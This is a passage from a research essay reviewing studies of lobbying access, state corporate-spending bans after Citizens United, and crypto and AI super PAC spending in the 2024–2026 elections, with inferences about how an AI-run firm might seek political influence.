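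Liu does not claim that the contributions caused the access. A lobbyist may give to a legislator because the two already get along. Random assignment solved this problem in the CREDO experiment, but the restriction to allies suggests a limit on that experiment. CREDO told each office that the visitors would explain why the legislator's "base" wanted the bill, so it approached these legislators as a friend. A donor from the opposing side might have been less welcome.

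### Whether a meeting changes anything

The CREDO experiment provides almost no evidence about influence. Only nine of the legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. The offices of several later cosponsors had not answered the emails. With so few cosponsors, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the meetings.

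A better test of influence is to send lobbyists to randomly chosen legislators and see how those legislators act. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, did this four times in two state legislatures. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well tried to brief legislators in person about bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 assigned to him, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills than legislators he had not approached. When a legislative staff member presented the same information to other legislators, support rose by about 4 percentage points.

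In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent out material about education funding and asked legislators to endorse it on Twitter, again with no detectable effect. The veteran's case is the strongest evidence, because he had almost complete access and the information was evidently persuasive when it came from someone else. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of facts from lobbyists. They did not test what happens when a lobbyist also brings money, and a tweet is a weak measure of what a legislator will do for a bill.

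Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists won support for their position by taking a legislator's aide to dinner, but failed when they made the same effort inside the capitol building. If that result holds up, access matters partly because it lets lobbyists build relationships, which is the part of lobbying that a firm without people would find hardest to reproduce.

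Contributions may also affect staff opinions directly. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior congressional aides and estimated that about 45 percent had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave money to their boss. Few aides would say so openly, so the researchers used a list experiment. Some people see a list of ordinary statements, and others see the same list plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements are true for them. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

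This is the most direct evidence here that contributions affect more than who gets a meeting, but it is not strong. A list experiment with 101 people gives an imprecise estimate, fewer than one in ten of the invited aides took part, and those who did were recalling their own past behavior. An aide's change of mind also may not change the legislator's vote. Researchers can study more directly whether money changes policy by looking at the end of state spending bans in 2010.

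### What an AI-run firm could take from this

None of these field experiments involved a non-human donor, so applying their results to an AI-run firm requires inference. *PoliticalSim* (2026) comes closest to testing such a donor, using a computer simulation in which language models play both the interest groups that lobby and contribute and the legislators who receive the money. With three of the four models, about 90 percent of the interest groups made contributions that served their own interests. This suggests that an AI system can plan political giving, but it cannot show how a real congressional office would treat the donor.

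An AI-run firm is unlikely to have trouble writing a request for a meeting. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell sent 32,000 emails about policy to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the rest. The response rates differed by only 2 percent overall, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Current models write far better than GPT-3. But the emails read like letters from constituents, so the legislators who answered did not know they were dealing with a machine.

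The CREDO experiment is encouraging for a firm without connections because the schedulers did not know who the donors were. Two words in an email gave the donors some of the access that a personal introduction might have. But CREDO had millions of members and had arranged meetings with legislators before, so a new company with an unfamiliar name might not get the same response.

The experiment also depended on roughly 2,000 CREDO donors, around a dozen in each district, who had given their own money, lived nearby and were ready to attend the meetings. Because of the ban on corporate contributions, an AI-run firm cannot become such a donor by giving from its treasury. It would need executives or staff who had chosen to give, and people willing to go to the meeting. CREDO's email did allow for a phone call, which a voice system could handle in principle, but an office that learned it was talking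 to software might well refuse.

The firm could truthfully tell an office that it pays for independent expenditures or funds a super PAC. Whether this would help it get a meeting depends on why offices favored CREDO's donors. A firm with millions to spend should do better than a group of small donors if offices hoped for money or feared that it would go to an opponent. But a firm with no members and no history in the district would gain much less if offices thought that donors were well informed or spoke for the party's activists. The firm would also have to avoid appearing to offer money for favors. Kalla and Broockman kept the email vague about who had received the donations for this reason, and a company that mentioned its super PAC while asking for help with a bill could easily give that impression.

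A firm that could not get a meeting might still reach the people who advise legislators. In a second experiment, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents' views if it came from a business than from ordinary constituents. Furnas and colleagues found that staffers were more willing to use information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their politics. Furnas suggests that wealthy interests may gain indirect influence by funding such research. An AI-run firm could pay for this research from its treasury without sending anyone to Congress, although it would rely on the think tank's people and reputation rather than its own.

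## What happened when state bans on corporate spending fell

Before 2010, 23 states prohibited companies from making independent expenditures in state elections, and 15 of them also prohibited unions from doing so. *Citizens United* voided all these bans at once. The other 27 states had no such ban, so researchers can compare the two groups to see how elections and laws changed where corporate spending had just become legal. Federal elections don't allow this comparison because the same rules apply in every state.

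*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compared the elections of 2006 and 2008 with those of 2012 to 2016 in the 15 states with consistent records. Independent spending grew by 127 percent in the states that lost their bans and by 48 percent in the others. In the first group, companies' share of all independent spending by companies and unions rose from 44 to 68 percent. But companies and unions together spent only about a fifth as much as the candidates raised.

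### Comparing the two groups of states

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The invented figures below show how it works.

| Republican share of state legislative seats | Before 2010 | After 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that lost a ban | 48% | 56% | +8 points |
| States that never had one | 50% | 53% | +3 points |

Republicans gained 8 points in states where the ruling struck down bans on corporate spending (first row). They also gained 3 points in states where the law stayed the same, perhaps because voters everywhere were unhappy with a Democratic president. Subtracting that national shift leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of the ruling.

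The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. One reason for doubt is that Republicans won a landslide ten months after the ruling and then drew many of the new district maps. If the landslide was bigger in the former ban states for reasons unrelated to corporate money, the estimate would wrongly include those extra gains. A few unusual states can also affect the result, because the law changed in only 23 states, even if a study covers thousands of races.

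### Which party gained

Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, estimated that *Citizens United* raised a Republican candidate's chance of winning a state house race by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 points or more in several states. They also found that Republican incumbents became more likely to run again and Democrats less likely to contest seats. Some of the effect may therefore have come from potential candidates deciding whether to run, before any advertisement aired.

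Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton (2020), in *After Citizens United*, also found that Republicans won more often and that legislatures became more conservative as a result. They treat the *Citizens United* ruling and *SpeechNow* as a single change because super PACs followed so quickly. They theorize that outside advertising draws voters' attention to individual candidates and away from party labels, so it can sway people who would otherwise vote by party.

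*How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (The Monkey Cage, 2017), an earlier version of the three researchers' work, estimates that Republicans gained five percentage points in their share of seats and three to four points in their share of votes. The gain in votes is more convincing, because new district maps can change how many seats a party wins without changing how many people vote for it.

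They also compared states by union strength. They found no clear effect on seats where unions were strong and companies relatively weak, but the Republican share rose by as much as 12 points where companies were strong and unions weak. This pattern supports their explanation, because if corporate money caused the shift, it should be largest where companies could most easily outspend unions. Balles (2024), in *The Impact of Citizens United*, found something similar in television advertising for governors' races. The Republican share of advertisements rose by 11 percentage points after the bans fell, and by 16 points in states that had banned only corporate spending.

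La Raja and Schaffner (2012), however, studied state legislatures as far back as 1935, a period in which 20 states introduced bans on corporate spending, and Gilens and colleagues report that the published versions of this work found little effect on which party held power or how often incumbents won. The longer period is an advantage, but legislators chose when to introduce those bans, perhaps in response to the same political changes that the study was meant to measure. The 2010 comparison is more trustworthy because the Supreme Court imposed that change on states that had not asked for it.

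There is fairly good evidence that Republicans gained when the bans fell, although the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The effect on polarization is much less clear. In 2017, Abdul-Razzak and colleagues reported a small increase in extremism, and in 2020 they reported no effect on polarization, while another team using a similar comparison found that polarization fell. The 2024 preprint *Did Citizens United Cause Democratic Backsliding?* argues that Republicans used their gains to weaken democratic institutions in the states. That argument depends on the Republican gain being real and adds steps that are harder to test.

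### Taxes, lawsuits and regulation

Republicans might win more seats without changing any law that companies care about, so their gains alone don't show corporate capture. Gilens and colleagues therefore studied two policies that affect many companies, the top corporate income tax rate and the rules on lawsuits for damages. For comparison, they also studied abortion and gun control, which matter little to most companies, and eminent domain, the power of governments to take private property, on which companies have mixed interests.

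They used synthetic control, which compares each state that lost a ban with a weighted blend of states that never had one, such as 60 percent one state and 40 percent another. They chose the weights so that the blend's tax rate closely followed the real state's rate from 2000 to 2009. Any gap that opened after 2010 is the estimated effect of the ruling. The method assumes that, after the matching period, the blend still approximates what the state's tax rate would have been without the ruling, but it doesn't require the two groups of states to have followed the same trend.

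From 2010 to 2016, corporate tax rates in the former ban states were about 4 percent lower than in their blends. In the eight states that had banned only corporate spending, the gap was about 8 percent. Lawsuit rules also moved in companies' favor, for instance through caps on damages. There was no significant change in abortion, gun or eminent domain law. A general move to the right is therefore a less likely explanation for the results, because it should have changed gun and abortion laws too.

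The Roosevelt Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics, wrote in a fact sheet that lawmakers in these states "cut corporate tax rates by 4 to 8 percent". These are percentages of the existing rate, not percentage points. A 4 percent cut lowers a 7 percent tax to about 6.7 percent, which is a useful saving for a large company but would not drastically change a state's finances.

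Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, dispute even this modest effect. Using difference-in-differences, they compared 21 states that had banned corporate spending with 27 others and found no statistically significant change in tax rates, tax rules or tax revenue. They conclude that the ruling had no effect on state taxes, and argue that synthetic control leaves too much to the researcher's judgement.

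Their conclusion is firmer than their evidence allows. Their best estimate for the corporate tax rate is a 5 percent cut, slightly larger than the one Gilens and colleagues found, but the margin of error includes zero. For most taxes, they can rule out cuts of more than roughly 10 to 20 percent, but not a cut of 4 percent. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, they describe a "small effect" on corporate tax rates. Rates in the former ban states fell below those in other states by 2 percent in the first half of the decade and by 9 percent in the second. A delayed effect is plausible because new legislators need time to pass a tax law, but a delay also allows more time for other causes to affect rates.

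The two studies disagree more seriously about the eight states that had banned only corporate spending. Gilens and colleagues found an effect twice as large there, while Slattery and colleagues again found no significant effect, this time with a smaller margin of error. One of the methods may therefore be misleading for these states. Slattery and colleagues did not examine the rules on lawsuits, so their study does not test that finding.

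A single firm might want a tax break of its own. One set of records covers 400 large deals in which states offered companies incentives to build or expand, worth about $164 million each on average. In these records, the former ban states did not make significantly more deals after 2010, or more generous ones, but the data vary so much from year to year that they could hide a moderate effect. The best evidence that spending changed policy concerns laws that help nearly all companies, and there is much less evidence that it bought favors for particular firms.

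### New entrants to politics

Akey, Babina and colleagues (2023) offer a more favorable account of the ruling in *The Impact of Money in Politics on Labor and Capital*. They argue that a few established firms dominate when lobbying and personal connections are the main routes to influence, because both are expensive to build. Election spending costs less to start, so once it became legal, younger and smaller firms could compete for politicians' attention, and politicians responded with policies that helped business more broadly.

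Akey and colleagues found that total income rose by about 2 percent in the former ban states relative to the others, with most of the gain going to workers. Growth was strongest in young firms and, among listed companies, in those with no record of contributions or lobbying. State agencies also took fewer enforcement actions for violations of labor and consumer law. They interpret these results as signs of a friendlier climate for business, but regulatory capture would also weaken enforcement. Workplace accidents did not increase, which is some evidence against capture.

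A 2 percent rise in a state's income is a surprisingly large result for a change in advertising rules, and other differences between the states could have produced part of it. Akey and colleagues checked the most obvious alternative causes, the shale oil boom and the 2008 financial crisis, and their estimate held up. Their election results are harder to reconcile with the other studies. *Increased Campaign Spending Grows the Economic Pie Instead of Splitting It Up* (2023) reports that governorships became more likely to switch parties, by 27 percentage points where Democrats held the office and 23 points where Republicans did. There are only 50 governors, so these figures are much less certain than estimates from thousands of legislative races.

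If Akey and colleagues are right about entry costs, election spending is the natural route to influence for a firm without connections, and an AI-run firm would resemble the young companies in their study. But their evidence does not show that the firms that spent money were the ones that gained. A young firm could have benefited from lighter regulation that resulted from someone else's spending.

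### Why companies spend so little

If election money can change laws, it is puzzling that companies spend so little of it. The economist Gordon Tullock noted this in 1972, when campaigns cost about $200 million and government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found that the amount was still puzzlingly small after three decades of growth in campaign spending.

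According to one earlier estimate, about $192,000 in sugar industry contributions in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, which would be a return of roughly $26,000 on each dollar. If such returns were available, other companies would rush to give until the returns fell. Yet 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC, and the average corporate PAC contribution to a legislator was about $1,400, when the limit was $10,000 for a two-year election cycle.

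Contributions may buy very little influence. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress, and in about three out of four tests money had no significant effect or seemed to reduce support. They also analyzed how often House members voted with the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points in their scores on a 100-point scale, while replacing a member of one party with a member of the other moved the score by more than 30 points. When they followed the same legislators over time, the effect of money disappeared.

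These results are compatible with the state studies. A company that cannot change a sitting legislator's vote may still gain a great deal by helping someone else win the seat. This is hard to do with small sums. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite estimates that an extra $100,000 moved the vote in a typical House race by no more than about one percentage point.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that most giving is consumption, much like giving to charity. People give because they enjoy politics, care about a cause or have a friend who asks them. If so, giving should rise with donors' incomes, whereas giving as an investment should rise with the amount of government money at stake. In races for governor from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose in step with personal income, and government spending made no difference after accounting for income. Even 94 top executives at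 12 large corporations gave only about $51 for every $100,000 they earned, close to the share of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns.

This explanation fits individuals better than companies. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept that corporate PACs tend to behave like investors, favoring powerful legislators and likely winners. They suggest that companies may give small amounts for small benefits, or that they pay for access. Managers may also like being part of the Washington establishment, they suggest.

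Their evidence also comes from a period when most campaign money consisted of small individual gifts, averaging about $115. They argued that these gifts protected politicians from special interests by making corporate money easy to refuse. That protection is probably weaker now. The Roosevelt Institute calculates that 100 billionaires supplied $2.6 billion in the 2024 elections, nearly a fifth of all spending. But this change mostly concerns rich individuals, and it does little to explain why most large companies hold back from campaign spending.

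Companies may also be leaving the spending to each other. A legislator who cuts taxes on an industry helps every firm in it, including those that spent nothing. Kenkel and Meisels build a model of outside spending around this temptation to free-ride, which can explain how influence might be valuable to an industry even though no single firm finds it worth buying.

### Whether backing a winner pays

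Successful companies contribute more to campaigns, so comparing donors with non-donors would make contributions look profitable even if they achieved nothing. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) avoids this problem by looking at very close elections, where the result is almost a matter of luck. If a firm profits from having a candidate it funded in office, its stock should do better after that candidate barely wins than after the candidate barely loses.

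The researchers collected data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades and found essentially no difference in stock returns. This held for Senate races and governors' races, for large and small firms, and before and after *Citizens United*. They also found almost nothing in a second test, which used betting markets to follow candidates' chances during Senate campaigns.

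Fowler and colleagues rule out a benefit of more than 0.3 percent of a firm's value, but a contribution could still be an excellent investment. For a company worth $10 billion, that limit allows a gain of up to $30 million from a PAC contribution of at most $10,000. The test would also miss any benefit that a whole industry shared, or that a firm gained by frightening legislators who kept their seats. It covers only contributions to candidates, which are small by law, so it doesn't show what a firm might get from millions in independent spending.

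Fowler and colleagues point out that managers within a company also face a free-rider problem. Corporate PACs depend on managers' voluntary gifts, but even a chief executive owns too little of the firm to recover a personal gift through a higher stock price. A company might therefore give less than its shareholders would want. Independent expenditures do not have this problem because the company pays for them directly.

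### Managers, shareholders and political spending

In *Corporate Politics, Governance, and Value Before and After Citizens United*, Coates (2012) suspects that companies spend too much on politics. In most industries, politically active firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had weaker shareholders, lower market values and more signs that managers were serving themselves. One of these signs was chief executives' use of corporate jets, according to the abstract of a draft on Election Law Blog. Managers may also have had their own political careers in mind, since 11 percent of those who were chief executives in 2000 and had retired by 2011 went on to political positions.

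The pattern did not appear in heavily regulated industries such as banking and telecommunications. Almost every firm there was politically active, and that activity had no relation to shareholder power or value. It looks more like an ordinary business expense.

Coates's correlations do not prove that politics lowers a firm's value, because a firm in trouble may turn to politicians for help. Shapiro and Dowson (2012), writing for the conservative Manhattan Institute, reviewed this research and concluded that it does not establish harm to shareholders. Coates also found that politically active firms lost value relative to their industries after *Citizens United*, which he treats as evidence against political spending being profitable. Akey and colleagues think these firms lost value because the ruling let in new competitors for influence, which would mean that their influence had been valuable.

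### How much an AI-run firm would spend

All these studies concern firms run by people, so any prediction about an AI-run firm is an inference from them. Different explanations for low spending lead to different predictions.

If companies spend on politics mainly because their executives enjoy it, an AI-run firm should spend less. An AI system gets no personal benefit from dinner with a senator or an ambassadorship after retirement. The drop should be greatest in industries such as retail, where Coates found the clearest signs of self-serving managers. It would be smaller if human owners told the AI to support their favorite causes, or if the AI had acquired political preferences in training and acted on them.

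If political spending is a good investment that cautious managers avoid, an AI-run firm might spend more. Some of this caution protects managers, who may fear embarrassment or an argument with shareholders. An AI system has less reason to fear either, particularly in a firm with a single contented owner. But caution also protects the firm, because customers can boycott an AI-run company too, and a competent AI would take that risk into account. Coates's results give only limited support to the prediction that AI-run firms would spend more. In most industries, firms with strong shareholders were less active in politics, which is consistent with shareholders holding managers back. But the politically active firms also had lower market values, so the shareholders may mostly have been preventing waste.

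If corporate campaign spending has low returns, or if most of the benefit goes to competitors, replacing human managers with AI changes little. An AI-run firm would have the same reason as any other to let the rest of its industry pay. It might still choose its targets better, for example by finding cheap state races in which one seat decides a bill that affects it more than its rivals. In regulated industries, where nearly every large firm is already politically active, it would probably spend about as much as its competitors.

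Gilens and colleagues also suggest that spending could be low because the threat of it may be enough to sway legislators. This would explain how a modest increase in spending could change tax law, and why the sums look too small for what is at stake. An established company may already have a reputation that makes the threat credible, but a new AI-run firm would probably have to spend heavily and openly in at least one election before legislators took its threat seriously.

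## The crypto and AI super PACs of 2024 to 2026

In a single election, crypto companies earned a reputation for punishing opponents. In 2024 their main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $41 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the industry's loudest critics. Brown lost, and Republicans partly credited crypto money, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) quotes Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasting that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

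In 2025 Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. AI investors and executives then copied Fairshake's method for the 2026 midterms. Both industries lost most of their expensive races that November, and Brown returned to the Senate.

### How Fairshake works

Fairshake raises a large fund, uses some of it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supports allies and possible allies in both parties, as Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. It publicly reported $193 million in cash at the beginning of 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so legislators knew about the money ten months before the election.

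Most of the candidates crypto groups support are likely to win anyway. In 2024, 53 of the 58 candidates whom crypto super PACs spent on won seats in Congress. White looked at the 39 candidates endorsed that year by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and 32 were incumbents.

Lang and Price (2026) report in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that Fairshake backed 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats for the House in 2026. The spending favored Republicans more heavily. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that Fairshake and its two affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats.

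The industry can influence a senator's vote without contacting the senator. Suppose a senator believes that voting against a crypto bill brings a one-in-five chance of a super PAC attack, and that an attack would lower the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Voting against the bill then lowers the chance of re-election by 2 points on average. A senator who cares little about crypto may decide from FEC filings and the news about Brown that opposing the bill isn't worth the risk.

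Fairshake can threaten many legislators with the same money, because it has to spend that money only against the few who defy it. The threat weakens when many legislators defy it together, because the money then has to cover more races. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race in 2026, so a fund of $193 million could pay for about three campaigns of that size.

A sure winner doesn't need the advertisements, so supporting one has to gain influence in some other way. White thinks it rewards loyalty and improves the super PACs' win rates. Sledge suggested another motive for the AI groups in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). They may want only "a few friends in Congress", because a few members can sometimes stop a regulation even if they could never pass a law.

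The method needs people with political experience, but donors can pay for them. Josh Vlasto, one of Fairshake's leaders, was a senior aide to Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. An AI-run firm that gave to Fairshake would benefit from Vlasto's judgement without hiring him.

Other industries have followed. The betting companies FanDuel and DraftKings each gave $19.5 million to a super PAC of their own, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026). Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, later put companies' reported spending on the midterms at $646 million, 40 percent more than in the whole 2024 cycle. Ten companies from crypto, technology and betting supplied half of the $517 million in the earlier count. Most large companies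 still spend little, as they did when political scientists first asked why.

### Who paid for the AI networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Vlasto, who also works for Fairshake, runs it with Zac Moffatt, the digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the main committee passes money to two super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican races.

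Its rival, Public First, started a few months later to counter its influence and supports stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state politics, where it opposes legislators who favor regulating AI. One is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, according to Particle News.

The table lists the largest known gifts and some smaller ones that help distinguish company money from personal money. The figures for Fairshake and Leading the Future run through March 2026.

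| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake and affiliates | Ripple, a crypto company | $48.5 million | Company |
| Fairshake | Coinbase | $33 million | Company |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | $50 million | Disputed |
| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Personal |
| Leading the Future | Perplexity, an AI company | $100,000 | Company |
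| Public First | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million | Personal |
| Meta's state committees | Meta | $65 million | Company |

The share of Leading the Future's money that came from companies depends heavily on who gave the disputed $50 million. Public Citizen attributes it to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and concludes that companies supplied two thirds of the super PAC's money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC records, lists the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, as individual donors of $25 million each. On that basis, Perplexity's $100,000 is the only company gift among the main donations, or about 0.1 percent of the total.

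The FEC records are more reliable for identifying who legally made the gifts. But Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so its founders' personal gifts align with the firm's interests. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' politics, although the Brockmans' wealth also depends on how the government treats the company.

Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections. The company's money and its chief executive's personal gift therefore have different legal purposes, though both help the same side of the debate over AI regulation.

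Ripple, Coinbase and Meta are the closest models for an AI-run firm because they paid from company funds. Leading the Future depends mainly on donations from very rich people. An AI-run firm without such owners or executives could give as much to a super PAC from its treasury, if it had the money, but it could not match the personal contributions these donors can also make to candidates and parties.

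### The fight over Alex Bores

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge, and $21.3 million of it concerned one candidate, Alex Bores. He was a member of the New York State Assembly running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, and he had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law regulating AI.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Together, these amounts slightly exceed Sledge's total. In June, Bores finished second in a crowded field to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

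The result doesn't show that Leading the Future's advertisements caused Bores's defeat, though the group could claim to have beaten a prominent supporter of regulation while spending about half as much as its rival. There was only one such race, Lasher might have won it without any AI money, and Public First's spending may have raised or lowered Bores's support. A fair test would need many similar primaries in which only some candidates faced such attacks.

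The policy gain is even less clear because Lasher, the winner, also campaigned on AI safety and might vote much as Bores would have. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Attacking a candidate over a little-known issue can make more voters aware of it.

The race might still have frightened legislators elsewhere. A state legislator considering an AI bill could see that its author might face an $8 million attack when running for Congress, but also that the author in this race received $15 million in support. When an industry is divided, each side's money weakens the other side's threat. Crypto companies faced no rival on this scale in 2024, so Brown's defeat was a clearer warning to legislators.

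After the primary, Leading the Future spent much more cautiously. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million in cash across its network. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI and its data centers had become. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

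### The November results

The industries' largest loss was in Ohio, where Brown decisively beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, in a special election. Crypto groups spent $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown, nearly five times what they spent on any other race. In September, before Fairshake's largest purchase, the tracking firm AdImpact already expected Republican advertising to exceed Democratic advertising by about $30 million.

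This result casts doubt on the claim that crypto money beat him in 2024. The industry spent over 50 percent more in 2026 and got the opposite outcome. The opponents were different, so the comparison is imperfect. But the political climate favored Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026, and that probably mattered more in both races than crypto advertising did.

Among competitive general elections, the AI groups spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, Darline Graham, while White counts nearly $4.1 million from her primary runoff onward. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

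Graham might have lost even without the AI industry's money. Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, where crypto groups spent $1.4 million on the losing side, and in Kansas, where an AI group spent only $81,000. A swing large enough to carry those states could have carried South Carolina too. Still, Andrews evidently thought data centers were a useful line of attack, which is some evidence that the industry's support had become a burden.

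Crypto groups had more success in Nebraska, where Fairshake's network spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent, and the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, kept his seat. Osborn had spoken well of crypto, so the network was protecting Ricketts, an ally on the Senate Banking Committee, rather than punishing an opponent. In Wisconsin, crypto groups spent $1.9 million supporting Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, but he lost.

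The crypto groups did better in primaries, where turnout is lower and party labels don't help voters choose. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs supported the winning side. Their largest failure in these races was a $10.3 million campaign against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for Senate in Illinois and then the seat.

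### What a win rate measures

Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White divided the races by how close they were.

| Count | Races won | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, all races | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| White, races with a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| White, competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% |
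| White, both groups together | 84 of 92 | 91% |

White's totals differ slightly from Fairshake's, but the disagreement is about how to interpret the wins. A super PAC that backed the same 74 favorites and tossed a coin to pick a side in each of the 18 competitive races should win about 83 of 92, or 90 percent. It would match Fairshake's record almost exactly even if its advertisements never changed a vote.

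White also calculates that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million in spending backed losers. This is a better measure of whether Fairshake got what it paid for, since it gives the Ohio race more weight than a $150,000 purchase in a safe district. But it depends heavily on Ohio. If Brown had lost narrowly, most of the money would have backed winners, even with the same advertisements.

A poor record in close races doesn't show that spending is useless either. Suppose a group enters ten races in which its candidates each have a 30 percent chance, and its money raises that to 50 percent. It would still lose about half the races, but it would win about two more than it would have without spending. Grigera Naón writes that the crypto groups' preferred candidates in competitive races faced uphill battles. To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would need to know how those candidates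 would have done without it, which can't be determined from win rates alone.

The success rate also depends on which races are counted. On the morning after the election, Lang and Price found that Fairshake had won 29 of the 34 general-election races it spent on, with several still uncalled. Only three of the six House candidates on whom it had spent at least $1 million had won. White counted competitive races that day, combining crypto and AI money, and found that the industries' side had lost nine of twelve. Stan reports that the AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost.

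The industries and their critics draw different conclusions. Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, took pride in helping Ricketts survive. Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, said before the results that crypto's position was "night and day" compared with two years earlier. The industry has gained a stablecoin law since 2024, which supports his comparison. White argues that Fairshake's leverage rests largely on legislators' fear, which the Ohio result should reduce. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, thought the elections had worsened the political climate for crypto.

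On the AI side, Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That is a generous reading, since Republicans Public First had supported also lost. Its network spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a candidate who then lost in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether legislators gave way

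If a super PAC's threat to spend money works, it doesn't have to spend it, so its spending records could look like those of a super PAC that nobody feared. Evidence of deterrence therefore has to come from legislators, especially from votes on which they would otherwise have opposed the industry.

The 2025 stablecoin law is consistent with the idea that Brown's defeat frightened Congress. But Lang and Price say the crypto-friendly legislators whom the industry helped elect in 2024 came together to pass it, which explains the law by who won seats rather than by fear. Some of those legislators may have favored stablecoins before they received any support, and a Republican government close to the industry might have passed the law anyway.

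Brown's public statements are more suggestive of influence. After losing in 2024, he softened his tone on crypto. He told the New York Times in August 2026, "I've not moderated", but added that crypto had a role in the economy. A candidate facing a very rich opponent has good reason to speak this way. But he may also have been responding to voters who own crypto, and we can't infer how he will vote from a milder tone in a campaign.

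The clearest test came on September 15, 2026, when the Senate voted on whether to advance the Clarity Act, the crypto industry's main goal in Congress. The bill would have set favorable rules for most of the industry. It needed 60 votes and received 49, with 50 against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Every Democrat and four Republicans voted no, though one of the four did so for procedural reasons.

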